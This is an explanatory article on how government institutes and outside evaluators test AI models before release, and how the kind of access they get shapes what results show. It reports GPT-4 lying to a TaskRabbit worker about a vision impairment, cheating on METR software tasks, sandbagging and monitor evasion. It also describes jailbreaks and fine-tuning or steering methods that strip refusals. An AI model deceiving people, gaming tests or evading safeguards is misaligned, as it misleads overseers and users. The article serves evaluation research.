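# Testing AI models before release without fine-tuning access: what government institutes are given and what their results can show

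## What testers examine before a model is released

Before an AI model is released to the public, testers examine what it can do and how it responds when people ask it for harmful things. Developers do most of this testing, and governments have done some since 2023. Governments care most about whether a new model could materially help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, make a biological or chemical weapon, or cause harm on a similar scale. The answer affects how a company releases the model. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

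The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its US counterpart is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It now appears under a third name in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which lists voluntary agreements with developers among its tasks. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model either.

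Government testing institutes exist partly because companies have a market incentive to press ahead whatever their own tests find. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) traces this concern in the UK institute's founding. But what outside testers can find out depends heavily on which version of the model the developer supplies. In the early cases, including Google's Gemini, they received a model already trained to refuse harmful requests and could not train it further. This raises the question of what testers can learn about a model's dangerous abilities under those conditions.

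### How a chat model is made

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude is a neural network, a very large web of connected nodes. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. Developers train the network in stages, adjusting the weights whenever its output is wrong. What the model can do and how it tends to respond depend on these weights.

The first stage is pretraining. The developer trains the network to predict what comes next in a huge amount of text, such as web pages, books and computer code. To predict well, the network has to learn grammar and facts, and also a good deal of programming, chemistry and computer security, because people have written at length about those subjects. The resulting model continues whatever text it is given. It may well follow a question with more questions, because many documents do.

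After the initial training, the developer trains the model further to follow instructions, using examples of requests with good answers and ratings of the model's own answers. This is a form of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples to change its weights and therefore its behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements in capability have come increasingly from techniques developers apply after the initial training, such as this one, and from extra computation while the model is in use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from making models bigger.

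The developer then trains the model to refuse harmful requests, a stage called safety fine-tuning that produces a safety-tuned model. The training examples now include requests for help with a poison or a break-in, and the model is rewarded for refusing them. This training changes how the model responds to such requests, but it isn't meant to remove the knowledge of chemistry or programming the model gained in pretraining. That makes the model's capabilities harder to measure, because it may refuse to show what it can do.

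Last, the developer places safety filters around the finished model. These are separate programs, also called classifiers. One may read the user's message before the model receives it, another may read the answer before the user does, and either can block what it reads. The developer can switch them off without changing the model's weights.

Companies treat refusals and filters as separate safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which describes how the company prepared GPT-6 Astra for release, places trained refusals in the "model layer" of the safeguards and monitoring systems in another part. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests (a jailbreak is a trick for getting past a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

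How often a model refuses requests also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers usually put before every conversation. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model refused far more harmful requests after xAI added its refusal policy to the system prompt. A tester whose system prompt differs from the one used in the public version may therefore measure a different refusal rate.

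### An exercise that the model declines

People who teach computer security use puzzles called capture-the-flag exercises. Someone hides a short string of text (the flag) on a practice machine and leaves a weakness through which a skilled person can get in and read it. Suppose a model has the skill to solve one of these exercises, and a tester who does not know this gives it the task.

In a test that involves breaking into computers, a model's safety fine-tuning may make it refuse because the request resembles a real break-in. The model may also write a correct solution that a filter then blocks, so the tester sees an error message or a stock apology. The tester records a zero in both cases, as she would for a model that tried and failed, so the score alone doesn't show whether the model refused, was blocked or lacked the ability.

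A tester can learn a little more by reading the transcripts. If the developer agrees to switch off the filters, she can learn more still, because she will see solutions that the filters would have blocked. Switching off the filters doesn't remove trained refusals, because those come from the weights, which haven't changed. Some trained refusals are still easy to get past. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, sometimes refused to reverse-engineer programs, but that asking again got past the refusal.

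A false negative is a test result that misses a capability the model has. Refusals, filters, clumsy prompts and missing tools can all cause one. So can sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. That possibility is harder to dismiss now that models more often distinguish tests from real use.

In December 2026 UK AISI reported results from a similar exercise on a much larger scale. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest simulated attack, on the network of a fictional research company. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* that the simulation took five months to build and that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. The models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from assisting in attacks. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the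 released model has stricter safeguards, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Both statements can be true, because the institute was measuring what the models can do and OpenAI was describing what a member of the public can get them to do. If the safeguards had been on, the models might not have solved the exercise, and the institute would have learnt very little about their skill.

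### Getting a model to show what it can do

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the institute's methods. Testers rewrite prompts and adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how varied the model's output is. They build software that gives the model tools, or that queries it repeatedly and feeds its output back to it. They also fine-tune the model and try to break its safeguards.

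Of these methods, only fine-tuning changes the model itself. In the capture-the-flag case, the tester can explain that the machine is a practice one, give the model a command line and let it try many times, all without altering the model the developer delivered. With fine-tuning access, meaning permission and means to fine-tune the model on her own data, she could also train it on solved exercises. That might make the model both less likely to decline and better at this type of task. She would have to keep the training exercises separate from the ones she scores, because otherwise the result could overstate what the model can do, a risk that AISI notes for elicitation generally.

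Testers can avoid refusals without training the model themselves if the developer gives them a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. *Jinx* (Zhao and Dong, 2025) describes such models as tools that leading AI companies use widely internally but that outside researchers could not get, and presents a substitute built from models whose weights anyone can download. With a helpful-only model, a tester no longer has to wonder whether a zero on the capture-the-flag exercise was a trained refusal. However, she still cannot add to the skills that the developer's training brought out.

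This is also different from a safety-tuned model with its filters off, which still has its trained refusals, although "without safeguards" can describe both. AISI asked for a helpful-only version alongside the release version, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and fine-tuning access. Even with all of this, the institute did not expect to find the limit of a model's ability. It wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim results close to what a well-motivated attacker might achieve, and it described its December 2026 findings, from models with no safeguards running, as a lower bound.

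### Capability, red teaming and safeguards

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would materially help cause severe harm. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, for example, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world critical systems without human intervention, though it can also meet the threshold on other grounds.

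Evaluators cannot responsibly test dangerous capabilities on real targets such as a working power grid, so they use stand-ins. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a non-profit's comparison of what AI companies test for, lists the contents of one developer's cyber evaluation: 58 capture-the-flag exercises in five categories, from attacking websites to breaking codes, three simulated networks, and 39 challenges from a set called Cybench. For biology, the tests include written questions about troubleshooting in virology. Some evaluators also run uplift studies, which compare people who have a model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. These studies are slow and expensive, but they come closer to measuring what matters most, how much difference the model makes to a person.

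A model that finds hidden flags on practice machines may still be unable to attack a defended company. AISI also found that performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a model that fails at cryptography may be good at attacking websites. It concluded that a low score in one area is not enough to judge how much a model could help in another.

Evaluations of this kind mostly use tasks written in advance and scored in a fixed way, so that testers can run the same set on the next model and compare results. In open-ended red teaming, experts spend time with the model and follow whatever looks promising. They may start from a known scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, or from only a goal, such as the institute's example, "make a lot of money". Red teamers can find things that no one thought to put in a test. However, the work takes many human hours, and the results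 are hard to compare across models because red teamers usually try each scenario only once. The term "red teaming" also covers probing both abilities and safeguards, so a report that "red teaming found no serious problem" is hard to interpret without knowing which was tested.

Safeguard testing measures how well refusals and filters hold up against people trying to get past them. Some developers report it separately from capability testing. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for instance, has one section on malicious use and another on dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities with both harmful and legitimate uses. The two kinds of test should be kept separate because a refusal counts differently in each. If the model declines the capture-the-flag exercise, the safeguard has worked, but a tester evaluating capability gets no measurement of what the model can do.

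UK AISI ran both kinds of test on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026. It tested the model's cyber abilities and had experts attack its safeguards. After six hours, the experts had a universal jailbreak, a single method that would unlock the cyber abilities the safeguards were meant to keep from users. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* also reports that OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its outside red teamers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. The institute could not properly test that final version itself.

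## The first cases: GPT-4, Claude 2 and Gemini

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions of the model to a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. The team, then called ARC Evals, later became a separate organisation, METR. The team wanted to find out whether GPT-4 could acquire money and computing power and keep copies of itself running on its own, an ability known as autonomous replication. Neither the UK nor the US had a government testing institute yet, and ARC had to work with whatever access OpenAI chose to give it.

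### GPT-4 and Claude 2

OpenAI described the test in the system card (a developer's account of a model's risks and how it addressed them) published with the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). ARC put the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. It then tested whether this program, given a cloud computer and a small amount of money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. ARC also tested smaller tasks that such a system would need to do, including running a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding its traces on the server it was using.

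In the best-known episode, the model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment, after which the worker gave it the answer. Even so, ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own.

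OpenAI openly acknowledged that this settled little. ARC could not fine-tune the model, and it never had the version that OpenAI released. The released version could take in longer texts and was sometimes better at solving problems, and OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in these areas had limited the earlier versions. It wrote that ARC would need to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the risk. ARC had not yet done so when GPT-4 went on sale. OpenAI's overview of the findings put the result more simply, saying that "the current model" was probably not yet capable of autonomous replication. A reader could easily take that to mean the model on sale, which ARC had not tested.

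The GPT-4 testers had better access than some later testers in one respect, because their model was less likely to refuse requests. Starting in August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts and gave them GPT-4-early, a version trained to follow instructions but with very few safeguards. This is close to what testers now call a helpful-only model. ARC was part of the same programme, so it probably had GPT-4-early or something like it, although OpenAI did not list the versions it supplied. OpenAI had also considered the model before any of this training, but the experts found that version too hard to use.

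Experts on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines and found that it sometimes saved several hours of research without losing accuracy. They could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances. If they were using GPT-4-early, that failure is stronger evidence that the model lacked the skill than the same failure by the released model would be.

OpenAI also published the model's average score on multiple-choice exams before and after its training on human feedback, which was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Scores on single exams changed more, in both directions. The model rose from 20% to 32% on one American mathematics contest and fell from 90% to 76.7% on a microeconomics paper. These results don't show what ARC would have found with the final version, let alone with a version it had trained itself, because multiple-choice exams don't test whether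 a model will refuse a request or can run a phishing attack.

ARC Evals also tested Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* lists ARC's work among the outside evaluations the company has taken part in, and ARC Evals wrote on its home page that it was partnering with Anthropic and OpenAI. ARC later published twelve tasks of increasing difficulty that it had tried on agents built from GPT-4 and Claude. The tasks ranged from finding information in a file system to carrying out a complete phishing attack with a fake website. These sources don't establish which version of Claude 2 ARC received or whether ARC could fine-tune it, so the case adds little about access.

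### Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro

In 2023, Google began working with a small set of outside groups, chosen for their expertise in areas that included cyberattacks, autonomous replication, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on the first Gemini models, the groups tested a December 2023 version of Gemini Ultra over several weeks. Google advised each group on what to cover and made its own experts available, but the groups designed their own tests and wrote their reports independently.

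The testers had black-box access, meaning they could send the model inputs and read its outputs but could not see or change its inner workings. Some typed into a chat window. Others sent batches of questions through an API, the interface that lets one program use another, and could adjust settings such as temperature and answer length. Google gave them a version close to the finished product, with safety fine-tuning already done and safety filters switched on by default. It did not give them the model's weights, access to its training data, or the model as it stood after pretraining.

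Testers who used the API could turn some of the filters down or off, but Google wanted most of the testing done with them on, to see what an ordinary user would see and to test more than the model alone. That is a reasonable way to test safeguards, but it doesn't reliably show whether a model has the information needed to make a weapon. If a group got nothing dangerous out of Ultra, this showed only that the group had failed to do so in a few weeks, using a safety-tuned model that was usually behind its filters.

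Google treated fine-tuning as a plausible threat. When its own red team planned attacks on Ultra, it considered attackers ranging from someone with little skill who would spend several hours on the model to a sophisticated attacker able to fine-tune it. The outside groups could imitate only the low-skilled attacker because they had no way to fine-tune the model.

Google also ran its own capability tests. It found that Gemini models with access to a command line could solve various entry-level capture-the-flag exercises but struggled with those that required longer exploration and planning. To assess biological, radiological and nuclear risks, specialists judged the models' answers to 50 adversarial questions in each field. Google concluded that the models were unlikely to provide information that would lead to catastrophic harm. This conclusion concerns the answers the models would give as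 well as the knowledge they contained.

The groups that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro had somewhat more freedom. According to Google's technical report on the model, they had black-box access to a February 2024 version for several weeks, through a chat window and an API, and could turn the safety filters down or off. They could not fine-tune the model. Google set much the same terms for Gemini 2.5 Pro a year later, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

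Google said the groups testing Gemini 1.5 Pro included academia, civil society and commercial organisations, and it paid them for their time. Some worked on the tests full-time, while others gave one to three days a week. Some probed the model by hand and described what they found, and others built automated tests that produced numerical results. They checked in regularly with Google's teams, which advised them on where to look next. Even with the filters off, the model still refused requests as it had been trained to, which hindered these groups more than it had the experts who tested GPT-4-early a year before.

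### The complaint that this was not deep access

In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who had been following the safety practices of AI companies, published a survey of outside testing on his new blog, AI Lab Watch. He argued that testers should have somewhat deeper access than users will get. If people with extra access still can't get a model to do something dangerous, that is stronger evidence that users won't either. He suggested giving testers a version without filters or refusal training, and ideally letting them fine-tune it. To assess the risk from stolen weights, testers would need deeper access still, because a thief could do anything with the model that its developer could.

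By this standard he found very little. As far as he could tell, METR had had no special access since its work on GPT-4 and Claude 2, although many people in AI safety believed it had standing arrangements to see new models before release. He listed "nothing" as the current entry for both OpenAI and Anthropic. He knew of one recent case, at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, and he called what it had shared minimal. Google had given the testers a model with safety fine-tuning and had not let them fine-tune it further.

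Part of his complaint was wrong. The original survey left out the testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a reader pointed him to the passage in Google's report that described it, including the sentence about filters. He apologised and corrected the text, which now applies the objection about filters only to Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Even this is slightly too strong, because the groups that used the API could switch off some of Ultra's filters. The rest of the complaint holds for both models.

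The leading American developers had all signed voluntary commitments at the White House that included outside red teaming, and Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all said they had done some. Stein-Perlman did not accept this as a substitute for outside evaluation before release, which by his count had almost stopped. He estimated that in red teaming, several experts might each spend about ten hours trying to get something dangerous out of a model, whereas a specialist evaluation team brings tests it has spent about 10,000 hours developing.

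Stein-Perlman was less sure how much of a burden outside testing is for a developer. Anthropic had said that working with METR took significant science and engineering support, but did not explain why. It described similar trouble with BIG-bench, a public collection of 204 evaluations by more than 450 authors, which took a lot of engineering just to install. Someone writing from METR's side blamed the difficulty on timing. Anthropic had been rebuilding the systems that ran its models just when METR needed them to be reliable, and both organisations were growing so quickly that the people in charge kept changing. Those problems should pass, but the risk of leaks, which Stein-Perlman also listed, comes back with every new model. Leaks could reveal release dates, a model's abilities or embarrassing examples. He could not see why it should be hard to share both ordinary API access and a version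 without safeguards. He proposed that developers should either switch off each safeguard for the test or openly defend it as part of their case that the model is safe.

### Whether the UK institute was among the testers

The Gemini tests matter for the history of government testing because people have taken them to be the first time the UK institute tested an unreleased model. The evidence for this is reasonable but indirect. Stein-Perlman wrote that Google had shared both Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro with outside groups "apparently including UK AISI", but Google did not name the groups. Its description of the 1.5 Pro testers doesn't mention a government body, though it says only what the groups "included", so the list may be incomplete. The payment is also a little odd if one of the groups was part of the British government.

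In the UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024), the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, confirmed that it had tested one frontier model before the developer deployed it, and wrote that the Chancellor had announced this in the Budget, but he named neither the model nor the developer. The report also covered a separate exercise in April 2024 on models that were already public.

Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only company to have given the institute access before release, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Together with Hogarth's statement, this makes it likely that the institute tested a Gemini model. It is less clear which one. A test finished by the Budget in early March fits the December version of Ultra better than the February version of 1.5 Pro, which outside groups had for weeks, but this is a guess based on dates.

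It's also uncertain whether the institute had the same terms as the other groups, since a government body might have negotiated more or less access. The Gemini reports are therefore good evidence of what Google gave its outside testers in general, but weaker evidence of what it gave the British government. The institute probably had only black-box access to a safety-tuned model, but neither Google nor the institute has confirmed this.

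### What the companies promised at Bletchley

If only one company had given the institute early access by April 2024, the others may have broken a promise, but accounts differ on what they had agreed to.

The British government had been announcing such access since the summer before. Morrison, in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*, reported the Prime Minister's statement that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would let UK researchers see new models early. In November 2023, at an international AI safety summit the government held at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would work together on testing new models before release (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). He said that eight companies would "deepen" the access they already gave to the taskforce that grew into the institute. The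 institute was to do the testing, but UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted that it was unclear on the day whether the agreement was binding.

Five months later Politico reported that the arrangement was not working. Anthropic had released Claude 3 in March without letting the institute test it first. OpenAI and Meta were about to release their next models, and four people close to the matter said neither had given the institute access. The AI Safety Newsletter took this to mean that the commitments had fallen through.

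Two of the companies commented to Politico. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before deployment "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and said that Anthropic was working with the institute on how governments might do it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, objected to companies "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction. He said Meta's main relationship was with the US institute. A single shared test would meet Clegg's objection to testing by many governments. Clark's objection is practical, but Anthropic had managed something similar with ARC Evals a year earlier, despite the strain on its engineers mentioned above. Neither man denied in these remarks that his company had made a promise.

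Stein-Perlman thought that the companies might not have made such a commitment. He called the commitments unclear and suspected that Politico and the government's press releases were mistaken. He thought the claims came from a summit session on safety testing whose published summary contained no specific undertakings, and he was puzzled that the companies had not cleared the matter up. By contrast, *Safety first?*, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI and society, states that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed before the summit to give the UK government's institute early access to their latest models. It lists this among several voluntary commitments that the government secured.

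The UK AI Safety Institute's own wording falls between the two. In the progress report, it referred to a "testing agreement at Bletchley", but described this as an agreement among 11 countries and the leading companies to collaborate on safety evaluations. A company could do that without handing over a specific model by a specific date. Most likely, the companies agreed to a principle and the government then made it sound like a schedule. That would explain how Hogarth could write of "real engagement" from the companies in May 2024, a month after Politico reported that most of them were holding back.

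Sunak also did not say in his announcement what kind of access a company would have to give. The promise as he put it did not require a helpful-only version or permission to fine-tune, so a developer could have kept it in full by letting the institute send questions to a model already trained to refuse some of them.

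## The kinds of access and what each allows

Access to a model can mean a login to the finished product, a copy of the weights, or one of several arrangements in between. If a model scores zero on a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester's kind of access determines which explanations for the score she can rule out.

### Versions of the model that a tester can query

Like any customer, a tester with only the public product uses the released model with its trained refusals, its filters and the developer's system prompt. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies this as no external access before deployment. Query limits can leave the tester with too few runs for a reliable result, and the findings come too late to affect the release. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington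 and Vermeulen, 2024) looked at six developers and found that companies enforcing their terms of service could suspend the accounts of researchers probing for dangers, and that few had an adequate appeals process.

The developer can instead supply the safety-tuned model before release, through an API and with its filters on. The tester can then automate her queries and report problems while the developer still has time to act. Automation matters most when the model rarely succeeds. If a model solves an exercise once in fifty attempts on average, a tester who tries it five times by hand has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes. With 200 automated attempts, that chance falls below 2%.

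*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least the ability to query the system, partly because the results reflect how it behaves in practice. This is an advantage over more artificial tests, but it depends on the developer releasing the system that was tested. A new system prompt or a later checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) can change the answers, as ARC's experience with GPT-4 suggests.

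If the developer also lets the tester switch the filters off, she can run the same exercise with and without them to see how much of the protection they provide. Casper, Kolt and colleagues point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that someone who can only query the whole system cannot study its filters separately. A developer can go further by showing the tester each filter's verdict on each message, or by letting her test a filter by itself.

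A helpful-only model also lacks the trained refusals, at least in principle. Refusals can distort a result, as some of OpenAI's own scores show. OpenAI tests its models on 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge someone would need to create a biological threat, and uses an expert score of 80% as a warning level. GPT-5.4 scored 65% when OpenAI gave no credit for refusals and deliberately incomplete answers, and 83.8% when it counted them as correct. The warning level falls between the two scores, so they don't show whether the model knew enough to reach it. A helpful-only version would probably have answered more questions and narrowed the range.

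### Visible reasoning and token probabilities

Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If the developer lets testers read it in full, they may be able to see whether a model that failed a task tried and failed, decided that the request was improper, or planned to do badly. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating.

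Undetected cheating can make a model look far more capable than it is. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either number a robust measurement.

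A model's written reasoning is useful evidence only if it reflects what drives the model's behaviour. Casper and colleagues cite research finding that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how the models reached them. OpenAI used an earlier model to search GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning for remarks about the tests, and warned that such remarks may not stay readable as training continues.

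A tester can get a different kind of detail from token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If only two tokens were possible, with logits of 2 and 0, their probabilities would be 88% and 12% at a temperature of 1, and 73% and 27% at a temperature of 2.

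A tester who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens can read off how likely it is to choose the right answer to a multiple-choice question, instead of asking it a hundred times and counting. The probabilities help less with a capture-the-flag exercise, because many different series of commands could succeed and the tester can't list them all. They also describe only the version being tested. A safety-tuned model may put nearly all its probability on the opening words of a refusal, which is little evidence of whether it has learned the answer.

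### Fine-tuning through an interface and with a custom objective

When a developer offers fine-tuning through an interface, the weights stay on its servers. The tester uploads examples, the developer's software trains a copy of the model on them, and she queries the result. In the simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with an answer for the model to imitate. The software adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss, which is high when the model finds the example answer unlikely:

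L = −Σ log p(token | everything before it)

The sum runs over the tokens of the example answer, so training on solved capture-the-flag exercises can both weaken the model's refusals and improve its skill. Casper and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a way to search for dormant abilities, since developers try to train harmful abilities away and a small number of new examples can bring them back.

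A custom objective lets the tester control the loss as well as the data. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) describes researchers adding terms that reward or penalise particular behaviour, or freezing parts of the network so that training leaves them unchanged. A tester could minimise L + λR, where R measures how readily the model refuses and λ sets the weight of that term. This might weaken refusals with less effect on the model's other behaviour.

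Bucknall and Trager list reinforcement learning separately. The tester supplies a reward, such as one point whenever the model submits the correct flag, instead of example answers. She needs to be able to recognise a success but not to produce one, so the method is valuable for testing skills beyond her own. The list of access methods by Charnock and colleagues lacks a separate entry for it.

### Activations and weights

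Activations are the numbers a network computes from its fixed weights as it processes a particular input. A tester with access to them can train a probe, a small classifier meant to detect something about the model's state from these numbers. Charnock and colleagues note that probes may help to identify sandbagging. A tester who can only read the model's answers might not be able to tell whether a failure is deliberate.

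Bucknall and Trager separate inspecting these internals from changing them, because a developer can permit one without the other. A tester who may change activations can switch off part of the network and see what happens. She can also add steering vectors (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*), which push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction, such as towards more caution. Steering it away from caution might weaken refusals without any training.

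An evaluator may also get gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. She can use them to search systematically for inputs that defeat the safeguards, including strings that look like nonsense and that a person would be unlikely to try.

Queries can reveal a problem, but no finite number can guarantee that there isn't one. Casper and colleagues go further in their case for looking inside a model, arguing that understanding its computation would give testers a separate source of evidence that a problem was absent. They acknowledge that the methods are imperfect and hard to scale, and a probe may find nothing because it is a poor probe. The evidence also comes largely from models whose weights anyone can download. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried full access of this kind on a closed model.

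Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets testers run any process on the model but not copy its weights. Testers with this access can fine-tune the model, compute gradients and study its activations. A copy of the weights would let them work without relying on the developer's systems, but it makes no further kind of test possible in Casper and colleagues' comparison of techniques.

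### Black, grey and white boxes

Bucknall and Trager sorted access into five categories. Four describe what a researcher does with the model (sampling its answers, fine-tuning it, inspecting it or modifying it), and the fifth, "meta", covers related versions of the model and information about it. They reviewed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers, and found that ordinary sampling was enough for many evaluations at the time, though preferably after dedicated fine-tuning. They expected this to change as evaluators tried to explain a model's behaviour as well as observe it.

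Casper and colleagues took the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing and security. They added "outside-the-box" for access to documents, training data and other information about how the developer built the model. Charnock and colleagues kept the first three terms for access to the model itself but put some methods in different categories.

| Access | What it adds | Charnock and colleagues | Casper and colleagues | Bucknall and Trager |
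|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Shows what any user gets, after release | None before deployment | Black | Sampling, if through an API |
| Safety-tuned model, filters on | Automated tests before release | Black | Black | Sampling |
| Same model, filters off | Separates blocked answers from wrong ones | Black | More than black | Not listed |
| Helpful-only model | Removes most trained refusals | Black | Not listed | Meta |
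| Visible reasoning | Helps explain failures and expose cheating | Black | Not listed | Not listed |
| Token probabilities | Measures likely answers with fewer queries | Grey | Grey | Sampling |
| Fine-tuning on the tester's data | Trains away refusals, trains in skills | Grey | De facto white | Fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning with a custom objective | Lets the tester choose what training rewards | White | De facto white | Fine-tuning |
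| Activations and gradients | Allows probes and stronger attacks | Grey to view activations, otherwise white | Grey for limited viewing, otherwise de facto white | Inspecting and modifying |
| Copy of the weights | Removes reliance on the developer's systems | Not listed | White | Inspecting and modifying |

The table shows that "black-box", as Charnock and colleagues use the term, covers the tests of both GPT-4-early and Gemini Ultra, although a failure to get dangerous help means much more in the GPT-4 case. The classification makes sense as a measure of how much of the model's interior the developer exposes, because a helpful-only version exposes no more than the public version does. But a tester may well learn more about dangerous abilities from black-box access to a helpful-only model than from grey-box access to the token probabilities of a model that refuses.

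It is also unclear which category fine-tuning belongs to. In their text, Charnock and colleagues follow Casper's definition and list it under white-box access, but their table puts fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box and reserves white-box for custom objectives. Fine-tuning isn't always restricted to trusted insiders. Harrington and Vermeulen found that by 2024 many developers offered it through their public APIs, while researchers often couldn't get base models (models as they stand after pretraining) or study the filters. A report on a test should name the version of the model and the methods the developer allowed, because readers can't learn either from a label such as "grey-box" or "white-box".

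### Information and time

Charnock and colleagues treat information about a model separately from access to it. They grade disclosure as minimal, substantial or comprehensive on each of four subjects: training data, how the developer will deploy the model, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. For safeguards, for example, a minimal disclosure lists the protections in place, while a comprehensive one includes direct access to the filters and the examples the developer used to teach refusals.

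This information can change what a result means. If a model scores zero on an exercise, the tester would want to know whether the developer's own staff had got it to solve the same exercise with better tools. The information also helps testers avoid wrong explanations. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who explained a model's odd behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it on human feedback, and who learnt from several credible sources after publication that the developer had not.

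Testers cannot establish everything they need to know by querying a model. In its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's assurances that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and had not put direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. If either assurance had been false, METR's results could have been misleading. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR raised a related worry that training might teach future models to evade the developer's monitoring instead of behaving better. It said that checking this would require deep access to the company's internal systems, which traditional pre-release testing does not provide.

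The third dimension of access is time. In one to three weeks, according to Charnock and colleagues, testers can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests, build tools suited to the model or repeat runs that went wrong. When METR discarded the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. Rewriting such tasks to close the loopholes and running them again could easily take longer than a short window allows.

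A short testing window limits fine-tuning most. Suppose the capture-the-flag tester has full fine-tuning access for five working days. She must prepare solved exercises, run a first round of training and check that it hasn't damaged the model's other abilities. If the result is poor, she has to work out whether the data, the settings or the model caused it, and train again. She can run the exercises she held back for scoring only after that. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning typically needs carefully chosen code and settings, which can take weeks or months of testing to get right. A low score after five days might therefore show only that she trained the model badly.

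A developer can save a tester some of this work by sharing its own code and settings. Access to token probabilities also saves time, because she needs fewer runs. But Charnock and colleagues argue that the three dimensions don't substitute for each other. A tester with a week can't absorb a thousand pages of documentation, and documents may not reveal a hidden behaviour that shows up in the activations. More time has a drawback even for the tester, since the developer may keep changing the model and leave her with results for a version it never releases.

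### The proposed access levels

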